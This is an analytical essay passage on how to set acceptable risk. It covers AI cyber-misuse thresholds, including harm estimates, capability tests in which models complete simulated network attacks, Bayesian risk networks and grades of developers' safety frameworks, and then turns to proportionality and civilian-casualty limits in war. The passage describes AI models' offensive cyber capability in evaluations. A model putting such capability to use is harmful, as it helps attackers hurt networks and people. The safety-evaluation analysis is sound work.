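The starting figure of $500 billion is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the later figures scale with it.

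| Yearly damage without AI | Harm added by public access | Share of that harm allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

A restricted-access system that let through 3 per cent of the harm would stay within the limit with the lowest starting figure but exceed it with the other two. Public access exceeds the limit with all three, and Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about this result.

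Other inputs are just as doubtful. The 60 per cent success rate comes from a test on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues also calculate a rate by multiplying the estimated chances of success for each phase of an attack, and get 8.4 per cent. That rate would reduce the $12 billion for ransomware to $1.7 billion. They also apply the 60 per cent rate only to the extra attacks. If the model raised existing attackers' success rate from 50 to 60 per cent as well, those attackers' 50,000 attempts would add another $20 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation.

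The proposed floor is based on a capability test instead of the dollar figures. A model would trigger stricter safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, after earlier models had failed every time. Anterola and colleagues, who propose the floor, argue that a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than a chosen success rate such as 5 per cent. Both models would have triggered safeguards under this floor. OpenAI's framework did require them for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold that could apply to Mythos Preview.

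In the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, because it helps with phishing and other simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore require a capability threshold much lower than the first successful attack, which is otherwise a natural place to set one.

It is also harder than it seems to measure whether a model never succeeds or sometimes does. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval that Anterola and colleagues specify, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs, and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs fixed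 in advance, which would stop a developer from choosing it to suit the result, but someone would still have to decide whether that number should be 10 or 50.

They could not propose a working floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against experience, and no independently validated test covers every stage of an attack.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

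Anterola and colleagues multiply single best guesses and leave a full treatment of the uncertainty for later work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Berkeley researchers, proposes Bayesian networks as a way to account for this uncertainty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected variables, such as a model's ability to write convincing messages and the strength of email filters, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that influence it. When new test results or incident reports change some of these probabilities, the user can recalculate the chance of harm. The researchers apply the method to phishing but do not recommend a particular threshold.

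A small invented network shows how it could work. A developer wants at most a 10 per cent chance that its model will double the number of successful phishing attacks within a year. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model can run convincing campaigns and a 70 per cent chance that email filters will keep up. If the model can run such campaigns, the chance of doubling is 10 per cent with good filters and 60 per cent with poor ones. If it cannot, the chance is 2 per cent. The overall chance is:

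0.5 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.02 = 13.5 per cent

This is over the limit. The developer then runs a test that 80 per cent of capable models pass but only 20 per cent of incapable ones do. The model fails, so the chance that it is capable falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and the overall chance of doubling falls to 6.6 per cent, which is below the limit.

If the developer had given the filters only a 30 per cent chance of keeping up, the same failed test would have left the overall chance at 10.6 per cent. The network shows that the decision depends on this guess, so the developer knows to investigate the filters next, but it does not make the guess any more reliable.

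### Whether developers should state an acceptable risk

Few developers have come close to stating a risk threshold. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. No company combined a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI received slight credit for its definition of severe harm, but the graders could not tell what chance of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

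The grades measure what companies have written rather than what they do. The graders adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so someone who rejects the comparison between those industries and AI will find low scores less worrying.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, most of them from early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but the views are the writers' own. They found that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. The writers argue that a company could justify this by showing that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion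 is below some percentage, but not by saying that it does not understand the risk.

The essay also argues that good risk management requires a number, even if it is a guess. NASA, for instance, often publishes both its estimated risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues suspect that AI companies avoid such figures because honest ones would look unacceptable to investors and policymakers. They base this on an argument about incentives rather than direct evidence of what the companies believe.

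The main argument for qualitative wording, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that AI risk is still too hard to estimate. Cohere, for example, leaves autonomous AI systems out of its framework partly because research on the likelihood of harm from them lacks mature methods. Companies also want room to adapt as they learn more, which may be pragmatic, according to the December 2025 grading. Numbers can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants and make it look rigorous. Participants in the OECD discussion said that precise probabilities can hide the value judgements behind them.

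These are good reasons not to let a risk estimate decide whether a company releases a model, but weaker reasons not to state how much risk the company would accept, since that is a choice about values and does not require a forecast. OpenAI could announce, for example, that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm a year, while admitting that it cannot yet show that a given model meets this limit. Its capability thresholds would still govern releases, but outsiders could then ask whether the High threshold is strict enough for that limit.

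## Proportionality in just war theory: judgement without a fixed ratio

Aviation and nuclear regulators set a number for the risk of death they will accept. The law of war instead forbids "excessive" harm to civilians and leaves commanders and courts to decide how much harm is excessive. Lawyers and philosophers call this limit proportionality. It is part of just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how its armies may fight. Philosophers in that tradition disagree about how precise judgements of proportionality can be, and about how much each side's soldiers and civilians should count.

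### Going to war and fighting it

Just war theory applies proportionality both to the decision to go to war (jus ad bellum) and to the way armies fight (jus in bello). Before going to war, political leaders must ask whether the destruction would be excessive compared with the good the war would do. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) gives the example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO had a just cause for war, but most people think a military defence would have been wrong because it would have risked global nuclear war.

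Once a war has begun, commanders must ask the same question about each attack. They may bomb a vital munitions factory even if this will unavoidably kill a few civilians nearby, but they may not kill thousands of civilians for a trivial military goal. The test applies only to civilian deaths that are a side effect. A separate principle, discrimination, forbids armies from targeting civilians.

Proportionality is easy to confuse with necessity. Jeff McMahan distinguishes them in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016): proportionality compares the harm an attack causes with the harm it prevents, while necessity compares the attack with other ways of achieving the same aim. A strike on a rocket launcher that would kill five civilians and save 200 is probably proportionate. But if the army could save the same 200 people by striking at night, when the street is empty, killing the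 five would be unnecessary.

Hurka argues that proportionality weighs civilian deaths against the harm a war would prevent, not the harm already suffered. In 2001, many people hoped that the American-led war in Afghanistan would kill no more Afghan civilians than the 3,000 people killed on September 11. But those 3,000 lives were already lost, and the relevant number was how many people further attacks would have killed if the United States had not gone to war. There is very little reason to accept civilian deaths in fighting an enemy that has killed 3,000 people but can do no more harm, and much more reason if the enemy has killed nobody but is about to kill 10,000.

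### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

The main legal statement of the principle is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 51(5)(b) forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States had not ratified the Protocol when Hurka wrote, but its army's field manual contained almost the same test.

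The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attacker could foresee. If good intelligence shows that a building is empty, attacking it does not become unlawful because a family was hiding in the cellar. An attack that was likely to kill 50 civilians for little gain remains unlawful even if it happens to kill none. Article 57 separately requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, which is close to a requirement of necessity. Neither article gives a number, and the Protocol has no scale for measuring military advantage.

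The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher bar for punishing individuals. In wars between states, it is a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage expected.

Suppose everyone agrees that two civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a munitions factory and that 1,000 would be excessive, but reasonable, well-informed commanders disagree about any number from 30 to 150. A commander who attacks expecting 80 deaths may be breaking the Protocol. However, a court should not convict that commander under the Rome Statute, which requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive, because harm is not clearly excessive if reasonable people who know the facts disagree about whether it is excessive at all.

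"Clearly excessive" also has borderline cases, because nobody could say whether disagreement stops being reasonable at 150 deaths or at 170. But a court that wrongly convicts someone in one of those cases will still be punishing an attack that was very probably excessive. The drawback is that the commander who expected 80 deaths escapes punishment even if the attack was unlawful.

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how much criminal law and moral judgement can differ. NATO planes flew above 15,000 feet, where anti-aircraft fire could not reach them but their bombing was less accurate. A report to the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that this was not a war crime. Hurka thought the conclusion was probably correct, given how vague the legal definitions were, but he doubted that the policy was proportionate. He found it hard to believe that occasionally flying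 lower to identify targets by eye would have led to more NATO deaths than civilian lives saved.

### Which goods and harms count

Weighing the good a war does against its harm requires deciding which goods and harms count. Hurka argues that the only goods that count are those contained in the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion or a genocide. World War II ended the depression of the 1930s, but a government could not justify killing people on the grounds that a war would end a recession.

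Some aims count in a war's favour only once a state has a sufficient reason to fight. Most people would say that the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women did not justify a war by itself. But once the Taliban had given the United States a just cause by harbouring terrorists, the benefit to Afghan women counted in the war's favour. Hurka treats disarming an aggressor and deterring future ones in the same way. Harms are not restricted like this, so a war's damage to the economy counts against it even though a boost to the economy does not count in its favour.

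For a single attack, the relevant good is mainly its contribution to the war's just causes. Hurka also counts reductions in the army's own losses in achieving them, since an army can't be required to sacrifice hundreds of soldiers to save a few enemy civilians. It follows that an army may justifiably cause more harm in fighting Nazi Germany than in fighting over the Falkland Islands. Soldiers on a side with no just cause can therefore never satisfy the moral test, because their attacks achieve nothing that counts. McMahan reaches nearly the same conclusion, pointing out that a military advantage for the Nazis was good only for the Nazis and could not make up for the deaths of innocent people.

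The legal test deliberately ignores this. Hurka thinks the law is probably right to apply the same rules to both sides, since both usually believe their cause is just. The entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another defence, that people reasonably disagree about how much intentions, risk and vulnerability matter, and that a law that punishes people should not depend on one side of those disputes. A neutral test of military advantage may therefore be easier for people with different moral views to accept, even if none of them thinks it exactly right.

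Hurka leaves unresolved whether civilian deaths should count fully against an attacker when the enemy hides among civilians. Some writers put most of the responsibility on whoever placed the civilians in danger. But if the enemy's wrongdoing removed the attacker's responsibility completely, NATO could have gone to war over Czechoslovakia without regard to the nuclear war that might follow, since the Soviet Union would have been in the wrong. Hurka sees many possible positions between counting such deaths fully and ignoring them, and no decisive argument for any of them. He thinks the economic sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which critics blamed for 500,000 children's deaths, may have been unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on the position taken.

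### Weighing what does count

Many of the goods and harms in war cannot be measured in a common unit. Suppose an invader's sole aim is to replace a country's government, and it will kill only people who resist. The philosophers Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that the victims may not fight back with lethal force, because nobody may kill merely to protect a political right such as the right to vote.

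Hurka replies that three things increase the force that victims of an invasion may use. The invasion threatens the rights of millions of people for many years, the invader backs its demands with a threat to kill, and people value their country as a kind of home, which they may defend more forcefully than other property. He thinks these together can justify killing, at least when a large democracy faces complete absorption. But he can't say how large or how democratic the country must be, because he finds no deeper value that would put self-determination and death on the same scale.

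Hurka offers only rough limits even for comparing lives with lives, which should be easier. He rejects any precise formula, such as 2.7 enemy lives for one of ours.

| Lives saved | Enemy lives taken | How many, according to Hurka in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | Soldiers | Almost any number |
| Own civilians | Soldiers | Almost any number |
| Own civilians | Civilians, as a side effect | Somewhat more than the number saved |
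| Own soldiers | Civilians, as a side effect | Roughly the number saved |

The last row involves two competing considerations. A government may give extra weight to its own soldiers because they are its citizens, but soldiers have accepted a risk of death that enemy civilians have not. Hurka finds neither consideration clearly stronger, so he treats the lives as roughly equal. An attack that kills 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is therefore not necessarily disproportionate, but an attack is disproportionate if it kills significantly more civilians than it saves soldiers.

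He became stricter in a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, where he gives extra weight to the fact that the army actively kills the civilians, whereas it would merely fail to save its soldiers. To justify killing 100 civilians, an attack must save rather more than 101 soldiers, though he doesn't say how many more.

Hurka gives two reasons to expect judgements of proportionality to be imprecise. They require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. And even people who agreed on all the facts could weigh deaths, freedom and economic costs differently. Better intelligence would help with the comparison but not with this disagreement.

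He nevertheless holds that people can measure roughly what they cannot measure precisely. For instance, an intervention that stopped the Rwandan genocide of 1994 would clearly have been proportionate, while a tactic that kills many enemy civilians to spare a few soldiers is not. These judgements are secure because the difference between good and harm is so large that any reasonable weighting gives the same answer.

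### McMahan's more precise judgements

McMahan agrees that some comparisons are very imprecise, such as civilian deaths against political freedoms. But if the only just cause of a war is to prevent the killing of civilians, the harms on both sides are of the same type, and he argues that judgements about the conduct of the war can then be "surprisingly precise". His example is Israel's invasions of Gaza in the years before he wrote, which the Israeli government justified as necessary to stop Palestinian militants from killing Israeli civilians. On that justification, the comparison is between Palestinian civilians killed and Israeli civilians saved. McMahan sets aside his doubt that the invasions were necessary.

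The acceptable ratio depends on assumptions about self-defence. Suppose someone can stop a murderer only in a way that will also kill innocent bystanders. Some philosophers think that each person has an "agent-relative permission" to favour her own life over the lives of others. McMahan shows how this could lead to a permissive ratio in war:

1. A person may kill up to two bystanders as an unavoidable side effect of saving her own life.
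2. She can transfer this permission to someone who defends her, and citizens transfer theirs to their soldiers.
3. Soldiers may do somewhat more for fellow citizens than those citizens could do for themselves.
4. So soldiers may kill up to three enemy civilians for each of their own civilians they save.

McMahan himself finds stricter assumptions more plausible. He thinks the reason not to kill an innocent person is generally stronger than the reason to save one, so nobody may kill one bystander to save one life, even her own. To estimate how many lives must be saved to justify killing one person, he uses the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. Most people think this is permissible. McMahan suspects philosophers have kept the number at five because fewer people would accept killing one to save three or four.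 A bomb also creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one, which many people think is harder to justify. He concludes that, by common intuitions, killing one civilian seems to require saving at least six.

The two ratios differ by a factor of 18. An army that killed 300 civilians would have to save at least 100 of its own under the permissive assumptions, but at least 1,800 under the restrictive ones. Under both sets of assumptions, the war is disproportionate if it saves 50 people and proportionate if it saves 5,000. If it saves 1,000, whether it is proportionate depends on which assumptions are right. McMahan's method therefore gives a precise answer only to someone who has already settled the underlying moral questions. His figure of six also depends on what he calls a speculation about why philosophers chose five for the trolley problem.

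The method is also difficult to apply to a single attack, because destroying one tunnel or launcher rarely saves particular people who can be counted. McMahan therefore suggests judging the war as a whole after it ends, and presuming that most of its attacks were proportionate if the war was. This may help historians, but it gives little guidance to a commander deciding whether to strike during the war.

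Even with a fixed ratio, the total numbers of people killed and saved may not settle whether an action is proportionate. McMahan imagines that soldiers may kill one enemy civilian for every five people they save. They can rescue 100 civilians in a way that will kill 20 others, which is exactly the limit. But the soldiers know that if they go, the enemy will kill ten of them unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more civilians. The totals would then be 110 people saved and 22 killed, which is again five to one. McMahan argues that the ten soldiers should not count among the people saved, because they would be in danger only as a result of the rescue. On his count, the soldiers would be killing 22 people to save 100, which is over the limit.

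He then changes one detail. The soldiers reasonably expect a safe mission, but the enemy ambushes them halfway through. Now they may kill the two civilians to save the ten soldiers, because proportionality concerns only the choice still ahead of them. In both versions, 22 civilians die and 110 people survive, so no one could tell from the totals alone which mission was permissible.

### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

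Armies can often protect their soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger, for example by bombing a building from the air instead of sending troops inside. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a code of military ethics that defends this in some cases. Critics accused Israel of following it in Gaza in 2008–2009. *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013), by Ziv Bohrer and Mark Osiel, describes the resulting dispute.

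Kasher and Yadlin argue that a state must first protect its own civilians and others under its control, then its soldiers, and only then foreign civilians outside its control. If terrorists and foreign civilians are in the same building, in an area the state does not control, Kasher argues that commanders should bomb the building rather than risk soldiers' lives by sending them in. Because the terrorists chose to mix with civilians, Kasher thinks a soldier could fairly ask why he should bear the risk. Kasher and Yadlin's code still requires soldiers to limit civilian deaths when they can do so without endangering themselves. But Bohrer and Osiel point out that Kasher and Yadlin don't consider whether the answer should change if the added risk to soldiers is slight.

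Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer reject this ranking. Soldiers have trained to injure others and protect themselves, and they should not shift the danger to people without that training. An army that claims not to intend civilian deaths must show it by accepting some risk to avoid them, whatever the civilians' nationality. Soldiers who come under fire from a roof should therefore try to get close enough to see who is in the building, or to aim directly at the attackers, before calling for an air strike. They do not have to take suicidal risks or make their mission almost impossible.

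David Luban reaches a similar conclusion but gives soldiers' lives more weight. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), he proposes a risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk to civilians from a safer tactic divided by the risk it removes from soldiers. Suppose a ground assault would be expected to kill four soldiers and two civilians, and an air strike no soldiers and ten civilians. The air strike would save four soldiers but kill eight more civilians, a ratio of two. Luban holds that lives are equal in value, so the ratio may not exceed one and the army must use ground troops. He also considers a stricter limit, on the grounds that soldiers have a professional duty to accept danger.

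Luban believes that the ratio will almost always be well above one, because modern soldiers have armour, training and medical support. Bohrer and Osiel doubt this, because the enemy may lawfully pursue soldiers but not civilians, and because civilians may flee, while soldiers who desert commit a crime. If they are right, Luban's rule would permit air strikes more often than he expects.

Bohrer and Osiel also object that a ratio of lives leaves out what particular soldiers contribute. Suppose an army learns that the enemy is about to assassinate its chief of staff and can prevent this only with an attack that will kill two civilians. Luban's limit would forbid the attack, but Bohrer and Osiel think few people would agree. Luban considers it double counting to value a soldier both as a person and as a military asset, especially if nobody else gets the same bonus. Bohrer and Osiel reply that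 the two kinds of value are separate, and that a soldier's military value varies with rank and mission.

Governments sometimes justify protecting soldiers by arguing that heavy losses could turn the public against the war and make it impossible to win. Luban rejects this argument because it implies that the less willing a country is to fight, the weaker its duty to fight justly. Hurka is more lenient towards politicians who truly face this choice, but not towards the nation as a whole, because the public's excessive preference for its soldiers creates the constraint.

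### Arguments for and against a fixed ratio

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that the word "excessive" gives commanders little guidance and is easy to stretch. A commander may have only minutes to decide on an attack, with incomplete information and soldiers' lives at risk, and one who wants to attack can usually find a reason to call the target important. A limit of, say, two civilians for each enemy combatant killed would be known in advance, and commanders could not stretch it to suit themselves. Outsiders could check compliance by counting the dead.

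McMahan discusses a version that counts lives saved instead of enemies killed. The law could, for example, allow an attack that unavoidably kills one civilian if it saves two of the attacker's own soldiers. This compares harms and benefits of the same kind, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the war is just. He still calls the option hopeless and thinks keeping the present law is probably the least bad choice for now.

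Supporters of a ratio can point to the principle of discrimination, which bans targeting civilians and already works as a simple rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that the ban draws a sharper contrast between intended and unintended killing than morality alone supports. But soldiers don't have enough information to weigh lives, and they need a principle they can apply. A ratio could be useful for the same reason, even if it sometimes gave the wrong answer.

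The main argument against a fixed ratio is that military advantage can't be measured by counting the people killed. Destroying an unguarded radar station may open the way for an entire air force without killing any combatants, while killing 50 soldiers far from the front may achieve almost nothing. A limit of two civilian deaths per combatant killed would forbid even one civilian death at the radar station but allow 100 in the attack on the soldiers.

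These imaginary strikes illustrate the same point with a constant ratio. Each would kill 10 soldiers and 20 civilians, and the army has no less harmful way of achieving its aim.

| Strike | What it achieves | Civilians per combatant | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kills soldiers who are cut off, out of ammunition and likely to surrender tomorrow | 2 | Clearly excessive |
| B | Destroys a bridge and delays an enemy advance by about a day, which may or may not matter | 2 | Borderline |
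| C | Destroys rocket launchers that would otherwise kill about 200 civilians | 2 | Not excessive |

A limit of one civilian per combatant would forbid all three strikes, including C, which saves ten people for every civilian it kills and so satisfies even McMahan's restrictive standard. A limit of three would allow all of them, including A. No limit on this ratio could allow C and forbid A, because the ratio is the same for both. Under the existing legal tests, by contrast, strike A would violate the Protocol and could be a war crime, while the commander who ordered B should not be convicted, because reasonable people could disagree about the value of a day's delay.

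Counting lives saved would separate A from C but would not settle B, since nobody knows how many lives the delay would save. Lawyers could instead give each target a score for military value and limit the number of civilian deaths per point. But someone would have to decide how many points a bridge is worth, which would require the same judgement the ratio was supposed to replace.

A ratio could also serve as a ceiling, with the ordinary test still applying below it. A ceiling of ten civilians per combatant would prevent some terrible attacks even if a commander misjudged them, but the decisions about A, B and C would be as hard as before. A ceiling low enough to prevent A would also prevent C, unless a senior officer could make an exception. Some armies have used numerical limits to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval.

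## Fixed civilian casualty limits in military practice

The US military has used a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, to decide who may approve an air strike. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than the NCV, the commander had to ask a more senior commander for approval. Journalists have since reported that the Israeli military set similar limits for strikes in Gaza. Critics worry that officers will treat such a limit as permission to kill up to that number of civilians. Supporters of the limits worry that officers facing the same facts will reach very different decisions without a number.

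### The American cut-off value

Before a planned strike, military staff estimated how many civilians it would kill. They worked out how far the weapon's effects would reach, identified the buildings in that area and estimated how many people would be inside at that time of day. According to Defense Daily, the process was supposed to account for the density of the area, the value of the target, and surrounding structures such as homes, mosques and bridges.

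Suppose a weapons store stands beside an apartment block, and a bomb would destroy the store and four flats. If each flat holds three people at night and one during the day, the staff would expect twelve deaths at night and four during the day. With a cut-off of ten, the local commander could approve the daytime strike, but the night strike would need approval from a higher authority. A smaller bomb that destroyed only two flats would reduce the night estimate to six.

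A strike could still be approved if its estimate was above the cut-off. A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill In Syria* said that the expected number of casualties determined which level of commander had to approve it. Military personnel had no clear-cut way to choose the cut-off and often relied on their own assessments, weighing the aims of the campaign against the likely reaction to killing innocent people.

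The limits varied between wars. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, as Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

In the campaign against Islamic State, the value also depended on the target and its location. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), a value of zero applied to targets that forces could hit with no chance of killing civilians, such as an isolated machine-gun position. Defense officials said the military had recently relaxed its rules to accept up to ten expected civilian casualties in some areas.

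Some journalists and human rights organisations called the cut-off value a war crime. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects this claim, citing the knowledge and intent that the Rome Statute requires of a commander. His argument concerns only commanders' criminal liability.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, and the change attracted little attention. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon would bring the value back or adopt a measure without numbers.

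### Reported limits in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli military chose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas fighter. They said it had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a senior commander.

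The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers were rarely allowed to risk ten or more. The newspaper also reported that the army halved the limit for some strikes on low-ranking fighters in November 2023. Its report drew on military records and interviews with soldiers and officials.

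Both reports give a figure of about 20, but they describe different kinds of limit. The +972 Magazine figure is the number of civilian deaths the army would accept for one type of target. The New York Times figure limits how many civilians an officer of a certain rank could put at risk. An officer could in principle respect the second limit and still reject a strike that would kill 15 people for little gain.

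The Israeli military replied to the +972 investigation that its procedures required it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and denied making such assessments for whole categories of target. In response to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had continued to follow the law. These replies are compatible with a limit on who may approve a strike, but much harder to reconcile with the claim that officers could kill a set number of civilians for any junior fighter.

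Later figures have mostly concerned the war as a whole. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) interprets a remark by the Israeli military spokesman Jonathan Conricus to mean that killing two civilians for every combatant was proportionate given the difficulty of the fighting, but concedes that he may have been talking about the proportionality of the whole war. Neta Crawford (2025), a political scientist at Oxford, cites a Guardian report on a classified Israeli intelligence database, whose figures indicated that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians, or nearly five civilians for each fighter. Israeli officials dispute the reported numbers of civilian deaths.

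Neither ratio can show whether the reported limits existed or whether officers kept to them. An army could have a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike and an overall ratio of one civilian per fighter if most strikes killed only combatants. An army could also kill five civilians per fighter without having any formal limit.

### Whether a limit becomes a quota

Officers might treat a numerical limit as a quota to reach. The New York Times reported that the Israeli high command allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials described this as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might think they had to reach the limit. The command removed it after two days.

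American experience gives little support to this version of the worry. Chappell (2017) reported the US-led coalition's claim that 0.35 per cent (about 100) of its 28,198 strikes against Islamic State between August 2014 and October 2017 had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. The coalition counted just over 800 civilian deaths. Outsiders thought the official figures were far too low, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Civilian Casualty Toll in ISIS War a Fraction of Independent Estimates* (2016) describes. But even if the true number of strikes that harmed civilians was ten times higher, more than 96 per cent harmed none, so commanders were clearly not trying to use up an allowance on every strike.

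A more plausible worry is that officers stop asking whether the target justifies the deaths once the estimate is below the limit. Suppose destroying a minor target would justify at most three civilian deaths. An officer who checks only that the estimate is below 20 could order a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit would then have replaced the legal test it was meant to supplement. Officers quoted by +972 Magazine described roughly this practice when the targets were junior fighters.

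The coalition's casualty rate is not enough to determine whether this happened in Iraq and Syria, because it does not show how commanders reasoned about the few strikes in which they expected civilian deaths. The 50 or more approvals in 2003 are also ambiguous, because commanders may have proposed only strikes with a very strong case, or Rumsfeld's review may have been a formality.

A limit also gives staff a reason to produce a low estimate. If the cut-off is ten deaths and the first calculation gives eleven, staff can avoid a delay by assuming that one flat is empty. A commander who wants to attack has a reason to underestimate deaths even without a limit, but a sharp cut-off makes small adjustments near it especially useful.

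Finally, a limit applies only to deaths that the staff expect. R. Scott Adams, who has studied how commanders apply the rule of proportionality, writes that attacks in which civilian harm is expected are far less common than attacks in which it is uncertain. If analysts mistake a family home for a barracks, they may estimate zero civilian deaths, and the strike will pass even a limit of zero. Better intelligence could prevent this error.

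### How much experts disagree without a number

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how consistently people apply proportionality without a fixed limit. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment's design and results in Hebrew.

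Each participant read about two attacks during a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions ruled out any less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity. Participants who considered the target legitimate were then asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians died, or up to a number of deaths they chose. They could also decline to answer.

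The academics and officers seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public's answers did not differ significantly between the targets. But the academics and officers who gave a number disagreed widely about what it should be.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
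|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

About half of these officers would have rejected an attack on the headquarters that was expected to kill 100 civilians. At least a quarter would have accepted 200 deaths. The median answer for the headquarters was 50, but a few enormous answers raised the average to 11,448.

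Statman and colleagues looked for differences within the groups that might explain the spread in answers. Lawyers' answers were similar to philosophers', and officers with combat experience answered similarly to those without it. Nationality mattered more, since the level of agreement differed between Americans and non-Americans among both academics and officers. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

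The experiment's figures for the headquarters come from only 66 academics and 99 officers, and its participants read invented cases with no staff to advise them and no lives at stake. In practice, officers also rarely have to name the highest number of deaths they would accept. They have to accept or reject an attack with a particular estimated death toll, and they may agree more often about that.

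The table suggests some agreement of this kind. At least three quarters of the academics and officers who gave a number would have accepted 30 deaths at the headquarters. They disagreed mainly about how many deaths above 30 would make the attack excessive. Statman and colleagues acknowledge that agreement would not show that the experts were right, since they could all be making the same mistake.

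Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen had objected more broadly to an earlier survey about proportionality. They argued in Just Security that outsiders often cannot see the military advantage of an attack and that surveys replace the judgement of a reasonable commander with public opinion. Janina Dill, whose research they criticised, replied there that she was also interviewing military practitioners to find out whether their views converged.

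This objection is weaker against the later experiment, which included officers and described the targets to them. Answers could still have varied partly because participants imagined different headquarters rather than because they weighed civilian lives differently. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers, which is slight evidence against the idea that military knowledge would remove the disagreement.

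No direct replication seems to have appeared. Related research on the public suggests that values explain part of the disagreement. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes studies, including one conducted in late 2023 as the war between Israel and Hamas began, in which people on the political left and right accepted different levels of civilian casualties. In another study, changing what participants believed their own political group thought did not change their personal judgements.

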